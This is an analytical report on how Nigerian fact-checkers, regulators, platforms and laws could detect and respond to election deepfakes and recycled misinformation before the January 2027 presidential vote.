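If INEC digitally signed every official video, a newsroom could check within seconds whether a declaration by Amupitan came from the commission. However, signatures would help only those who had the original file. Social media and messaging apps often create a new version of an uploaded file, which may remove the signature, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it either. Most genuine recordings that Nigerians receive will therefore have no signature, so a missing signature won't show that a recording is fake.

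A signature also cannot show that a caption is true. A properly signed photograph of a crowd in Oyo is still misleading if somebody says it shows voters in Ekiti.

### Human forensic checks

When software gives no clear answer, forensic experts can often learn more from the recording and its circumstances. To check a leaked call between a collation officer and a party boss, for example, they would first look for the earliest and cleanest copy, because each new copy may lose evidence. They would then listen for sudden changes in background noise, unnatural breathing and words that do not fit the sentence. A spectrogram can also show where two pieces of audio were joined.

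They could then compare the voice with verified recordings of the officer. Some tools learn how one particular person speaks, which can work better than a general detector. The comparison is much easier with Amupitan than with a ward official who has never appeared on television. Such a tool failed in a Venezuelan case that anlen and Wojciak mention, because there were too few public recordings of a local journalist.

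The last step is to check the story. Investigators would ask where the officer was at the time, whether the call appears in phone records and whether anyone changed the result sheets as the speakers had planned. Such evidence can settle a case when analysis of the audio cannot, but gathering it takes time and usually requires help from people who may not want to give it.

WITNESS's experts have had mixed results. They could not reach a conclusion about recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela because the sound quality was too poor. Before Ghana's last general election, however, they noticed that their software had wrongly flagged an audio recording of the president as fake. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his speech as a deepfake, the experts confirmed that it was authentic. They found this difficult to demonstrate because the lack of visible joins is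 much weaker evidence that a recording is unedited than a single join is that it was edited.

Nigerian fact-checkers most often use the commercial detectors Hive Moderation and Illuminarty, according to Fatimah Quadri of The FactCheckHub in TechCabal's *Road to 2027*. She considers speed the main challenge, because false stories often spread faster than corrections. In the same article, the AI ethicist Kingsley Owadara recommends combining software with human review and labelling each finding with a level of confidence. This is good advice for INEC, because confidently calling a genuine recording fake on election night would be worse than the frustration of saying it cannot tell yet.

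### Recycled stories

Recycled photographs are usually much easier to expose than deepfakes, because the original is often still online. A fact-checker uploads the picture to a reverse image search engine, which shows where similar pictures have appeared. If the "Osun crowd" was already on a news site in 2023, the caption is false, and the fact-checker can publish the older page as proof. DUBAWA, for example, found that a photograph of "Ekiti residents" came from an event in Oyo.

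The software can match a picture even when the copy is not exact. In one simple method, it shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives a fingerprint of 64 digits. Saving the picture at lower quality changes few or none of these digits, so two fingerprints that differ in only three or four places probably come from the same picture. Modern search engines use more elaborate fingerprints, so they can also match many cropped or mirrored copies. For a video, the fact-checker takes several still frames and searches for each.

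A picture is not necessarily new just because a reverse image search finds no match. It may have circulated only in private groups or on pages the search engine never visited. An AI-made picture often has no earlier copy, so in Ekiti the lack of a match for the crowd picture added only a little evidence to the detectors' scores. Reverse searches also do not work on fabricated phone calls, as anlen and Wojciak point out, because there is nothing to find.

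Fact-checkers can use claim matching to find old claims repeated in text. The software turns each sentence into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "INEC has shifted the election" and "The commission has moved polling day" get similar lists. It then looks for the closest sentences in a database of checked claims. If the underlying language model works well enough in Hausa, the software can match a Hausa message with an English fact-check. Chinonso Okoye, an adviser to the governor of Anambra State, told TechCabal, without citing a test, that claim matching could halve fact-checkers' response times.

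Someone still needs to confirm the match, because small differences can change whether a claim is true. A message that INEC had changed the election date was true in February 2026, but the same message would probably be false in January 2027. A useful database therefore has to record when each finding applied.

Other software tries to detect false stories from their text alone. Ogunrinde and Yusuf's *A culturally aware NLP approach for fake-news detection in Nigerian online media* describes a classifier built from 10,000 Nigerian news articles in English, Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. But a text classifier learns what false stories tend to look like, and a forged postponement notice can be almost identical to a real one. The only way to tell them apart is to ask INEC or check its website.

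The Nigerian group FactCheckAfrica offers an app called MyAIFactChecker, where users can enter a claim or headline and get an assessment within seconds. When TechCabal described the app, it could not check audio, images or video, but its developers were working on adding this.

### Coordinated campaigns

To find a coordinated campaign, investigators need to look at how accounts behave together, because each post may seem ordinary. They first collect posts on a subject, with the account name and exact time of each. They group posts that have the same or nearly the same text, picture or link. They then draw a network, connecting two accounts whenever both posted the same thing within, say, a minute of each other. Accounts that do this repeatedly form a dense cluster.

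Repeated matches in timing are stronger evidence of coordination than a single match, which often happens by chance. If 300 accounts each posted once at a random moment during the same hour, about 750 of the 44,850 possible pairs would post in the same minute. The chance that a particular pair would do so on five separate occasions is about one in 778 million. But real people do not post at random. Thousands react when a television station announces a result, so investigators should compare the suspicious cluster with ordinary accounts discussing the same event.

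Shared text is becoming weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Organisers used to give their accounts a message to copy, but a language model can easily write three hundred versions of it, some in Pidgin and some in Hausa. Software that compares meanings can still group these posts, but it will also pick up voters who independently hold the same opinion. Timing and links between accounts are then more useful. Investigators can look for accounts that started on the same day, changed their names at the same time, promote the same little-known website or mostly repost one another.

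Even a tight cluster of accounts may be innocent. A party can openly ask its volunteers to post a slogan at noon, and fans of a candidate often copy one another. Outsiders can seldom prove from public posts that accounts are hiding a connection, as DUBAWA found with the two accounts that spread the picture of Obi with Abacha. The platforms have better evidence because they can see whether fifty supposed voters log in from one phone or pay for advertising with the same card.

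Nigerian investigators depend on the platforms for much of this information. Alor and Eweje report that participants at the regulators' May 2026 meeting in Lagos complained of opaque and slow platforms, weak monitoring systems, limited expertise and inadequate moderation in local languages. NITDA's monitoring room and INEC's planned systems would face the same limits. TechCabal reports that the Center for Collaborative Investigative Journalism is developing ElectionWatch, a tool to help journalists find patterns of election misinformation on platforms such as TikTok and Telegram. Its developers are training it on Nigerian electoral data.

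### Private messages on WhatsApp

None of these methods can scan private WhatsApp messages. The app encrypts each message on the sender's phone and only the recipients' phones can decrypt it, so WhatsApp, INEC, NITDA and fact-checkers cannot read it in transit.

Without reading their messages, WhatsApp can find and block accounts that send in bulk, because it knows which accounts are in contact and when. When a user reports a chat, WhatsApp also receives recent messages from it. Researchers can join groups that have public invitation links, and anyone can look at public channels. WhatsApp labels messages that have been forwarded many times, which warns recipients that a "personal" voice note may have come from a stranger, but the label does not show who made the recording or whether it is true.

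Public groups are an imperfect guide to private ones, because a group that advertises its invitation link probably talks about politics more than a family or church group does.

Tip lines let fact-checkers see messages from encrypted chats without surveillance. A fact-checking organisation publishes a WhatsApp number, and users forward suspicious messages to it. Software compares each message with a database of checked claims and known pictures. If there is a match, it can reply with the fact-check at once. If not, the message goes to a person, and everyone who sent it can receive the answer later. The software can also check voice notes by converting them to text first, although this will work less well in languages with little training data.

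The number of people who send in the same message can also help fact-checkers decide what to examine first. If forty people in three states forward one recording within ten minutes, fact-checkers should probably examine it before a recording that only one person has sent. The senders' copies could also help them find an earlier or cleaner version. Because a tip line collects messages that people already doubt, a much smaller share of a detector's alarms will be false there than in a general scan.

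A tip line will still miss a lot. People who believe a message have little reason to report it, so the most convincing fakes may be reported late or never. Many voters will not know the number, and party supporters could flood the line with genuine material they want called fake. Report counts are therefore a poor estimate of how many people have seen a message. On election day, the fact-checkers would also need enough people who understand Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin, because a recording translated the next morning may already have misled voters.

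## Who acts once a fake is found?

A detector or a tip line can identify a fake, but someone then has to tell voters, contact the platforms and decide whether to call the police. No single Nigerian authority does all of this. Regulators met in Lagos on 12 and 13 May 2026 and tried to work out who should do what, as Alor and Eweje record in the proceedings. The organisers included UNESCO and the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports democracy abroad.

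Five of the thirteen government bodies invited to the meeting did not attend, including the Office of the National Security Adviser, which coordinates cybersecurity, and the Nigerian Communications Commission, which regulates the telephone networks. Those who attended still gave both of these bodies important jobs.

### The division of duties

Daniel Ukpai of NDI presented a map of who is responsible for what. The table combines his map with the agencies' own accounts of their work.

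| Body | Its part when a fake spreads | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| INEC | Gives voters correct information about the election | Relies on other agencies for regulating content and enforcement |
| NITDA | Monitors public posts and asks platforms to act | Platforms decide under their own policies |
| National Broadcasting Commission (NBC) | Supervises radio and television | The NBC Act does not explicitly cover online platforms |
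| Nigerian Communications Commission | Deals with telephone networks, including text messages | Absent from the May meeting |
| Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria | Vets political advertisements before release | Anyone with a phone can post without vetting |
| Office of the National Security Adviser | Coordinates cybersecurity and the response to cybercrime | Absent from the May meeting |
| Police National Cybercrime Centre | Investigates suspected crimes | Cannot act just because a post is false |
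| National Human Rights Commission | Receives complaints and defends free expression | No recorded part in approving takedown requests |
| Fact-checkers | Examine claims and publish findings | No power to remove anything |

Duties are clearest for radio and television. The NBC oversees more than 800 stations, and between December 2025 and January 2026 it trained about 500 of its staff to apply its broadcasting code. It would deal with any station that aired a fake, but the proceedings contradict themselves on whether it can legally punish a station. An official from the Ministry of Information thought a direct call to the editor might often work better than a formal sanction.

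Responsibility for online posts is harder to assign. One working group found no direct overlap between the agencies' legal mandates, but in practice NITDA, the NBC, the police and the National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre may all deal with the same harmful post. The police's cybercrime centre and the cybersecurity centre under the National Security Adviser both use the initials NCCC, which can add to the confusion. Ukpai considered this fragmentation among agencies a bigger problem than any lack of laws.

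The police wait for evidence of a crime, such as incitement or a direct threat to public safety, before acting. Egbunike Nnamdi Emmanuel, of the police cybercrime centre, said officers cannot arrest people simply because a post is false or offensive. The centre's election desks monitor the internet and can refer non-criminal cases to a regulator. A person who thinks officials have gone too far can complain to the human rights commission through an app or a free telephone line, 6472.

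### A fake concession 48 hours before the vote

The organisers used invented cases to test how the agencies would work together. In one, an AI-generated video of a candidate conceding defeat appears 48 hours before election day. For the coming presidential election, 48 hours before the vote would be Thursday 14 January. The video spreads on every platform, and threats and widespread outrage follow within hours.

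Two groups discussed the case and divided most of the work by channel. The NBC would handle broadcasters, while NITDA and the communications commission would handle online platforms and text messages. The groups would refer possible crimes to the Ministry of Justice, the police and the Attorney-General's office, and they expected the human rights commission to protect citizens. The division is sensible, but it does not cover the first hour, when somebody has to establish that the video is fake and say so.

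The organisers asked who would verify the video, but Alor and Eweje record no answer. INEC's AI Division, by then almost a year old, would have been an obvious choice. In the general discussion, participants agreed that regulators urgently needed to be able to identify AI-generated material themselves instead of relying only on outside fact-checkers. So a fact-checking organisation would probably reach a verdict first.

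The candidate might act even faster, for example by going on live television and discussing that morning's news. Viewers could reasonably believe the denial, because a candidate has little reason to concede two days before a vote and then falsely deny it.

The groups also did not say who should tell the public first. INEC seems the natural choice. Without waiting for a forensic examination, it could announce that the vote was going ahead and that the candidate's name was still on the ballot, which would be true even if the video were genuine. However, Bayode acknowledged at the meeting that public confidence in INEC had seriously eroded. Some voters might be more willing to believe the candidate's own party or independent observers.

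To stop agencies from contradicting one another, the groups wanted shared codes of practice and an "escalation matrix", a chart of which problems go to whom. Gabriel Odunsi, of the organisation Techsocietal, proposed a similar chart that lists who does each task, who answers for it, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. This would help here because the agencies would have to put one name beside "verify the video". The proceedings do not include a completed chart for this case.

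The groups did say who would contact the platforms, but this step could also go wrong. A NITDA representative said the agency is often the platforms' first point of contact, particularly when the National Security Adviser's office directs it to act. Waiting for that directive could cause delays. Another working group thought the platforms already knew which government offices to deal with. Even so, a company could receive a request from INEC to label the video and another from NITDA to delete it. Ukpai warned that agencies had to coordinate to avoid giving conflicting instructions.

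The human rights commission was responsible for protecting speech, but no recorded step would let it see a takedown request before NITDA sent it. A broad request could lead platforms to remove a comedian's parody of the concession or a news report that showed the fake to debunk it, and a mistaken one could suppress a genuine recording. Participants worried that agency heads who owe their jobs to politicians might struggle to act independently, and complained that the public cannot see which posts the government asks platforms to remove. Once a fake had gone viral, they generally preferred warning labels and quick public clarifications to takedowns.

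### Two other exercises

In another exercise, an AI-generated video claimed that the election authority had secretly altered the results. Within two hours the claim had spread to a popular television station and to text messages across the country. This case is harder for INEC because the video accuses the commission. Few people who believed the accusation would accept INEC's word that the video was fake, so an independent examination would matter more than in the concession case.

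The moderators pressed participants to define when a false claim was serious enough for the authorities to act. Alor and Eweje report no agreement on a threshold. One possible rule would be to act immediately on claims that could stop people voting or provoke an attack, and to leave disputed political opinions alone.

In the last exercise, which involved no deepfake, false messages about voting places, eligibility and polling times spread in two local languages two weeks before an election, mainly among rural voters. INEC's corrections did not reach the same people. The platform admitted that it had too few moderators who understood the languages and a backlog of urgent reports.

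The groups gave more practical answers to this case. INEC would take the lead in asking the platform to remove, quarantine or label the messages, while local media and influencers would help spread the correct information. A takedown request might join the platform's backlog, so local media would probably reach voters sooner. In the case of the concession video, NITDA and the communications commission would deal with the platforms instead. The agencies could reasonably use a different lead for each kind of fake, but they would have to agree on this beforehand.

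One working group said Nigerian institutions could not respond fast enough to disinformation in an election or crisis. It blamed weak coordination, skill gaps, slow platforms, political reluctance to act and uncertainty over who should speak to the public.

### INEC's proposed coordination mechanism

INEC proposed a National Election Information Integrity Coordination Mechanism at the May meeting. The agencies would use it to share information in real time, follow joint response protocols, deal with platforms consistently and give the public a single message. This would address several of the gaps in the concession exercise, but the proposal, as the proceedings present it, does not specify who would be in charge, who would examine suspect recordings or when it would start.

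The NBC proposed a joint election task force with INEC, NITDA and the communications commission. Working groups instead wanted the National Security Adviser's office to lead a joint monitoring room, NITDA to lead the monitoring of online risks, and INEC to lead cooperation with civil society and other partners. In the evaluation afterwards, one participant listed a joint task group among the hardest changes to make and said choosing a lead agency might be difficult.

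The proceedings date from May, so they do not show whether INEC created the mechanism later. In October, Dave Leichtman, who directs Microsoft's work on elections, discussed a related idea, a shared monitoring room. He said the company would send somebody to a local "situation room" if invited, according to The Sun Nigeria's *Microsoft, Google strengthen election safeguards* (2026). This is weak evidence that nobody had yet invited Microsoft to one, five months after the Lagos meeting. A working mechanism would need a named lead agency, staff on duty overnight and an agreed list of people who may contact each platform.

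### NITDA's monitoring room

NITDA has run an Election Monitoring Situation Room for three election cycles. Its staff use AI-assisted tools and keyword searches to find harmful election material in public posts. They follow threats on live dashboards and share their findings with INEC, the NBC, the National Security Adviser's office and others. NITDA says it does not intercept private encrypted messages. Keyword searches could also miss a public voice note or video if its caption contained none of the search terms.

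Ayodele Bakare, who presented NITDA's work in May, reported that the agency had addressed more than 500 misinformation incidents in previous election cycles. He also reported "48-hour communication channels" with social media platforms and the removal of fake accounts. Alor and Eweje do not define these terms or give a further breakdown.

An incident could be one post or a story that thousands of accounts repeated. "Addressed" could mean that a platform deleted something, that NITDA published a correction or that an official sent an email. If the figure covers all three cycles, the average is about 170 incidents per cycle. It would be more informative to know how many requests the platforms refused, how long they took to act on the others and how often NITDA reported genuine content.

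The reference to 48 hours is just as ambiguous. It may mean that platforms reply within that time, or that NITDA keeps a line open to them for two days around each election. An open line would be very useful in January, but a 48-hour reply would be of little use against the fake concession, because the platform's answer could arrive on the morning of the vote.

NITDA also said that platforms had removed millions of harmful items and accounts under a code of practice it developed with the NBC and the communications commission. That total is not limited to elections. Participants argued that raw figures were not enough for research or holding anyone to account, and urged NITDA to publish more detailed reports.

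### Why takedowns can take hours or longer

Bakare acknowledged that international platforms may take hours or longer to act on a request from NITDA. He attributed the delays to internal reviews, company policies and time differences.

The review is slow partly because a false post does not automatically qualify for removal. Emmanuel explained that companies check a request against Nigerian law and their own rules, and that some companies come from legal cultures with strong protections for speech. A reviewer must also understand the language and the context. For example, one post could use the fake concession clip to deceive people, while another could show the same clip as part of a fact-check.

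Edetaen Ojo of Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian organisation, criticised platforms for moderating African material from places such as Silicon Valley and Dublin. Whether the time difference matters depends on where a platform makes the decision. Dublin is one hour behind Lagos in January, so a moderator there would be awake at about the same time. But if the decision had to go to California, a request sent from Lagos at 7 a.m. on election day would arrive at 10 p.m. on Friday, California time.

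Language adds another delay. Adewolu Adene, Google's head of government affairs in West Africa, admitted at an October forum on AI and democracy that the company had too little training data to detect harmful material reliably in Nigerian languages. He said it would be "deceitful" to pretend that Google had perfected its system. One of the May working groups also complained that major platforms had no physical offices in Nigeria, which makes it harder for officials to follow up a request.

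Adene said that YouTube receives about 500 hours of video every minute. It uses AI, human moderators and user reports to decide what to examine. A report can lead YouTube to remove a video, limit its distribution or block a channel, but removal is not automatic, according to The Sun Nigeria.

The rule that reports don't remove videos automatically is frustrating when a report is correct, but without it a party could organise its supporters to take down genuine footage of vote-buying. Some governments' takedown requests are also attempts at censorship, as one participant in Lagos pointed out, so platforms need time to check them.

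Even a fast takedown can miss copies, including those people have already saved to their phones or forwarded on WhatsApp. When removal takes too long, NITDA relies on fact-checks and public warnings, and works with the security agencies if there is a threat to public order.

### What the technology companies have promised

TikTok has made the most specific public commitments of the large social media companies. On 16 November 2026 it announced a taskforce for the Nigerian elections, with staff from its cybersecurity, misinformation and integrity teams. It also promised to act against deceptive behaviour, misleading AI-generated material and false information about how to vote, allAfrica reported.

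An Election Centre inside the app, developed with INEC, will explain voting procedures. DUBAWA will supply videos about how misinformation spreads and how people use AI to mislead others. Premium Times also reported restrictions on political advertising, partnerships with fact-checkers and training that TikTok ran with the Nigeria Union of Journalists for more than 300 journalists. These steps are useful, but the reports do not mention a maximum response time, and the Election Centre helps only people who open it.

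Google promised less in October. Adene said it was working with civil society groups to help its systems understand local expressions, but he gave no target or deadline. The Sun Nigeria reported on 15 October that Google and Microsoft had pledged to block deceptive AI content. It is hard to see how Google could fully keep that pledge in languages where it admits its detection is weak.

Microsoft offered more detail. Besides promising to restrict AI images of candidates, it lets people report misleading election material and unauthorised uses of a candidate's likeness. Its analysts monitor cyber threats and disinformation, including campaigns linked to foreign states. Its AI tools will compare candidates' positions without recommending a candidate, and the company treats INEC as the authority on when, where and how to vote. None of the best-documented Nigerian fakes spread mainly on a Microsoft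 service, so its main contribution is likely to be information rather than takedowns.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, pledged in late October to help INEC deal with false claims (Suleiman, 2026, *Meta, Google, Microsoft to support INEC in tackling false claims*). The pledge is general and does not commit Meta to removing a particular kind of fake or answering INEC within a set time. Meta does not seem to have made a separate public pledge for WhatsApp, which is a serious gap because voice notes spread so easily there.

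Several of the Nigerian fakes reached large audiences on X, which is not among the technology companies named as backers of the October forum. X may have made commitments elsewhere.

Meta, Google and Microsoft are also supporting an AI hackathon with INEC and the organisation Rise Networks. Suleiman (2026) reported in *INEC, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Rise Networks launch AI hackathon* that applications would close on 12 November, the final would take place in Lagos on 16 December, and selected projects would then receive technical support. The presidential vote is exactly one month after the final, with Christmas and New Year in between. A team could probably launch a simple service in that time, such as a page that answers questions about voting, but relying on a new deepfake detector without more testing would be risky.

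### Fact-checkers and newsrooms

Fact-checkers do much of the work that nobody took on in the concession exercise. Participants in May thought that fact-checkers and other civil society groups often identified and debunked viral falsehoods faster than regulators did. Fact-checkers can publish a finding without permission from a minister or a platform, but they cannot require a phone company to hand over records or a platform to reveal who controls an account.

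Some civil society groups can check claims on the ground. Yiaga Africa places supervisors across Nigeria's local government areas who send reports to a central database in Abuja. If somebody posts that gunmen have attacked a polling unit, Yiaga can ask someone nearby whether it happened.

Rosemary Ajayi of the Digital Africa Research and Safety Lab, which has monitored elections since 2011, said that civil society groups have to "knock on the door of every regulator" to report a threat. She wanted one central body to receive their warnings. She cited the fact-checkers' coalition as an example of how organisations can pool their work. Her group plans to publish regular bulletins on digital risks.

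Newsrooms can limit the damage by not repeating a fake. At an event on 3 December 2026, Olatunji Rilwan Disu, the Inspector-General of Police, listed several kinds of false report that could set off violence, including invented attacks on polling units, premature results and old videos presented as new. According to allAfrica, he asked journalists to confirm such claims with independent sources and to correct their mistakes promptly. Media experts at the same event called for stronger editorial oversight, allAfrica reported in a separate article.

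This is good advice, though it can conflict with the pressure to publish first on election night. An editor who receives the fake concession could wait for the candidate's campaign to answer before broadcasting it. If rival stations have already played the clip, the editor could report that it is circulating and unconfirmed, without playing it. That report would still tell more people about the fake, so it makes sense only when many listeners have probably already heard of it.

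The International Press Centre, a Nigerian media organisation, is monitoring broadcast stations and more than 20 print and online newspapers for misinformation and hate speech. Its director, Lanre Arogundade, warned in May that journalists who cannot verify material may end up spreading disinformation themselves. About 300 journalists took part in TikTok's training, too few to give each of Nigeria's 800 radio and television stations one trained person, even if all of them worked in broadcasting.

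## What does Nigerian law say about election deepfakes?

Nigeria's Electoral Act, gazetted in March 2026, has no rule on deepfakes and does not mention AI in its campaign rules, offences or definitions. Using a deepfake can still be an offence, because several sections punish false statements regardless of the tool used to make them. For example, it is an offence to publish a fake declaration, whether or not it was made with AI.

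INEC does not appear to have added a rule of its own. None of the 53 clause headings in its *Regulations and Guidelines for Political Parties, 2026* (2026) mentions AI, although ten clauses deal with rallies and campaigns.

### False statements under the Electoral Act

The table shows which sections come closest to the fakes most likely to appear in January.

| Material | Section | Penalty | Main difficulty |
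|---|---|---|---|
| Fake declaration or invented result | 124(4) | Four years in prison | Unclear whether honest mistakes count |
| Forged result sheet | 119(1) | Up to two years in prison | An edited image may not count as a "result form" |
| False report that a candidate has withdrawn | 127(b) | Up to 200,000 naira, six months in prison or both | A concession is not clearly a withdrawal |
| False claim about a candidate's character or conduct | 127(c) | Up to 200,000 naira, six months in prison or both | Protects only people a party has nominated |
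| False notice that a polling unit has moved | 132(c) | 2 million naira or three years in prison | The trick must affect somebody's vote |
| Campaign material in the last 24 hours | 100 | 3 to 5 million naira, six months in prison or both | Covers true and false material alike |

Section 124 would apply to a fake video of Amupitan naming the winner. It punishes anyone who publishes a result they know to be false. It also punishes publishing a result that differs from the signed certificate of return, the document INEC issues to the winner, and this second offence does not clearly require the publisher to know that the result is wrong. Read literally, the second offence could cover an observer group whose honest tally turned out to be wrong. Section 124 probably does not cover the totals on neis.ng, because the Act defines an election as one held under the Act, and November's exercise was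 a test with dummy ballots.

Most deepfakes that smear a candidate would fall under section 127. The prosecution must show that the statement was false, that the publisher had no reasonable grounds to believe it, and that it was calculated to affect the candidate's chances. The test is fair, but the penalty is very small. The maximum fine is one-fifteenth of the minimum fine for an individual who posts truthful campaign material on election day.

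The Act's list of offences has no specific rule against lies about how to vote that are meant to stop registered voters from voting. Section 118 punishes people who knowingly publish false statements to stop others from registering, but registration for January has closed. INEC would have to rely on section 132, which bans using a "fraudulent device or contrivance" to interfere with somebody's vote. A forged text message could count as one, but the prosecution would probably have to find a voter who stayed at home or went to the wrong place because of it.

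The ban on late campaigning in section 100 begins on Friday 15 January for the presidential vote. It covers anyone who circulates material for or against a party or candidate through any print or electronic medium, which seems broad enough to include social media. The ban is unlikely to deter an anonymous forger, and it might discourage a candidate from rebutting a fake that Friday, since a public denial could look like campaigning.

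The Act also restricts inflammatory campaigning. Section 96 bans abusive language likely to injure religious or ethnic feelings or provoke violence. Its penalties for such language apply only to parties, candidates and people seeking nomination, so they would not cover a supporter posting from an anonymous account. The fine for a party is 10 million naira for a first offence but only 5 million for a later one. Section 101 applies to everyone and bans campaigning on religious, tribal or sectional grounds, but only where the aim is to promote or oppose a party or candidate. The fake Yelwata news broadcast of 2025 might therefore have fallen outside it.

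INEC's legal officers, or lawyers it appoints, must prosecute all these offences. The same officers may also have to defend INEC against election petitions after the vote, which would leave them less time for deepfake cases. In April 2026 Amupitan told broadcasters that enforcement gaps, overlapping regulators and the growth of digital media could weaken the new Act, as TheNigeriaLawyer (2026), a legal news site, reported.

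A candidate who lost after a deepfake circulated would find it very hard to overturn the result. Petitioners can argue that corrupt practices or breaches of the Act made the election invalid, or that the winner did not receive most of the lawful votes. A court can uphold the result despite a breach of the Act if officials substantially followed the law and the breach did not substantially affect the outcome. A petitioner would struggle to prove that a deepfake had such an effect. If a petition is brought on grounds the Act does not recognise, the court must fine the petitioner at least 10 million naira and the lawyer at least 5 million.

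### The Cybercrimes Act

Police are more likely to use the Cybercrimes Act, which the National Assembly passed in 2015 and amended in 2024. Section 24, usually called the cyberstalking section, covers messages the sender knows are false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or to threaten life. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of 7 million naira, according to *Precious Eze Chukwunonso*, a case profile by the Committee to Protect Journalists. That fine is 35 times the maximum fine for smearing a candidate under the Electoral Act.

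The section has no special rule for AI, and falsity alone is not an offence. The offence would fit someone who fakes a declaration to bring angry crowds into the streets well. It fits a faked bribery confession less well, because the aim may be to win votes without causing disorder. Someone who forwards either fake honestly believing it is real should not be guilty.

This fits the statement by Egbunike Nnamdi Emmanuel, of the police cybercrime centre, that falsity alone is not grounds for arrest. According to Alor and Eweje, he added at the regulators' meeting in May 2026 that the 2024 amendment had changed the threshold for cyberstalking, so an online insult might no longer be a crime. In such cases, he said, police may refuse to act and advise the complainant to seek a civil or regulatory remedy.

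Within a month, police cited section 24 after arresting a man over an allegedly false security alert on social media. Rapheal (2026) reported the police spokesman's statement in *Man in police net for spreading ‘false’ security alert on social media*. The arrest may have been consistent with Emmanuel's rule, since a false alarm can cause panic, but the police would need evidence that the man knew the alert was false and wanted to cause disorder.

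The Presidency was less careful about that distinction. On 4 June, presidential adviser Bayo Onanuga wrote that police had arrested a Nigerian over an "alarming post" about security in Abuja. He did not name the person, who may have been the man in Rapheal's report. According to allAfrica, Onanuga said the arrest showed that "reckless users" of social media would not go free. He did not say that the post was false, and recklessness is a lower standard than the knowledge that section 24 requires.

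### Broadcasting, advertising, data and platforms

Radio and television stations have a stricter duty to check what they air. An NBC representative told the May meeting that the Nigeria Broadcasting Code prohibits false information, and that a station airing unverified AI-generated election material would face "Class B" sanctions. It is unclear whether the NBC can legally impose these sanctions, and civil society participants objected that ministers can influence such decisions.

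The NBC has sent stations guidelines on political broadcasting and on AI-generated content, but Alor and Eweje do not describe what the AI guidelines require. The Electoral Act requires publicly owned stations to give parties equal airtime at similar hours, but this would not stop a station from airing a fake.

The Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria, which vets political advertisements, requires them to be clearly sponsored, verifiable and free from distorted claims and misrepresentation. A deepfake of an opponent should fail all three requirements. The council's official told the meeting that the same standards apply to the ruling party, but did not mention a compulsory AI label.

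Data protection matters because a false message is more convincing when it includes the voter's name and correct polling unit. Parties can lawfully obtain much of this information. The Electoral Act requires INEC to give every party the names and addresses of newly registered voters each year, and anyone may buy a certified copy of a voters' register. INEC's regulations also require each party to keep a digital list of its own members, with their addresses, polling units, photographs and national identification numbers.

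INEC requires parties to keep these membership lists secure. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission oversees political microtargeting, the use of personal data to aim different messages at different voters. The commission relies mainly on registration, audits and compliance checks. These could expose a party that misused its list, but probably only after the messages had gone out.

The code of practice for online platforms requires major platforms to register in Nigeria and report each year on takedowns and harmful content. NITDA admitted at the meeting that enforcement of existing national frameworks was ineffective. A yearly report would also come too late to help voters during a campaign.

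The NBC wants clearer authority over online content, and amendments to its founding Act were before the National Assembly in May. No AI bill appears to have become law in time to fill the gap on election deepfakes.

### The fake Tinubu audio

The authorities got an early chance to apply these laws on 27 May 2026, when a TikTok user posted a video containing a fake recording of President Tinubu, which the caption called a leaked voice note. Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) describes the video, in which the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, seemed to play three WhatsApp voice notes and react to them. Somebody had laid a cloned voice over a video of Otse. The voice made controversial claims about insecurity in the South-East, the 2027 elections and opposition figures, according to another report by TheNigeriaLawyer (2026).

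Onanuga first blamed Otse and called for his prosecution. ICIR's *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored ‘Tinubu audio’* reported that the audio was not in the video Otse had originally posted. On 4 June, Onanuga announced that police had arrested another man, Ifechukwu Dennis, in Benin City, and accused him of being the source of the fake voice (ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency*). He said the police would issue their own official statement (News Central TV's *Police Arrest Man Behind AI-Generated Tinubu Voice*, 2026).

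Soon after the arrest, BusinessDay reported a whistleblower's claim that the police had the wrong person. The digital investigator Femi Folorunsho also faulted the arrest, though he may be the whistleblower. These objections do not prove that Dennis is innocent, but Onanuga's announcement is weak evidence of who made the recording because he had already wrongly accused another man that week or the week before.

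No charge, trial or release seems to have become public in the six months since the arrest. Onanuga did not name an offence in the statements that news outlets quoted, so it is unclear whether the police relied on section 24 or another law.

If prosecutors used section 24, proof that Dennis made the recording would be strong evidence that he knew it was false. They would still have to prove his purpose. Claims about insecurity in the South-East could inflame people, but somebody might also fake them to gain followers or embarrass the president. If Dennis only shared the recording, it would also be much harder to prove that he knew it was false.

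The Electoral Act would be an awkward alternative. Section 127 would apply only if the APC had already nominated Tinubu when the recording spread, and only if invented remarks count as a statement about his "personal character or conduct". They probably do, since the recording presented them as his own words. INEC would have to bring the case, and the maximum penalty is a fine of 200,000 naira and six months in prison. The ban on late campaigning did not apply because the recording spread almost eight months before the vote.

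The mistake by Onanuga, an adviser to the president, is a good argument for requiring proof that a person knew a post was false. He published a false accusation against Otse, presumably believing it was true. He would have committed an offence under a law that punished every false post.

### A new offence or fewer arrests?

In *Safeguarding Nigeria’s Elections in the AI Era*, an opinion article from African Liberty, Ayomide Eweje argues that neither the Electoral Act nor the Cybercrimes Act covers misleading AI-made material, so forgers can act without fear. Eweje wants the National Assembly to create a specific offence for content intended to misinform voters and to require labels on AI-made campaign material. Eweje also wants platforms to label such content and restrict repeat offenders.

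Existing Nigerian law covers some misleading AI content. Publishing a false election result carries four years in prison, whether the result appears in a deepfake or in text. Prosecutors have also used ordinary fraud law against an alleged AI fake. Arise's *Court remands Lagos businessman over N230m forex scam* reports a six-count case over an investment scheme that allegedly used an AI-cloned image of Peter Obi. The defendant pleaded not guilty. Fraud law is useful in that case because victims allegedly lost money, but voters deceived by a deepfake usually lose none.

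Eweje is right that the law has gaps. The clearest are the weak penalty for smears and the lack of an offence of lying about voting procedures, but lawmakers could fix both without a law about AI. They could extend the rule on false statements about registration to voting, so that it covers a forged text message, a cloned voice and a recycled postponement notice. Under a law limited to AI, prosecutors would also have to prove in every trial that AI made the material. That would be difficult, because detectors are often unreliable and a defendant could hire an expert to testify to that.

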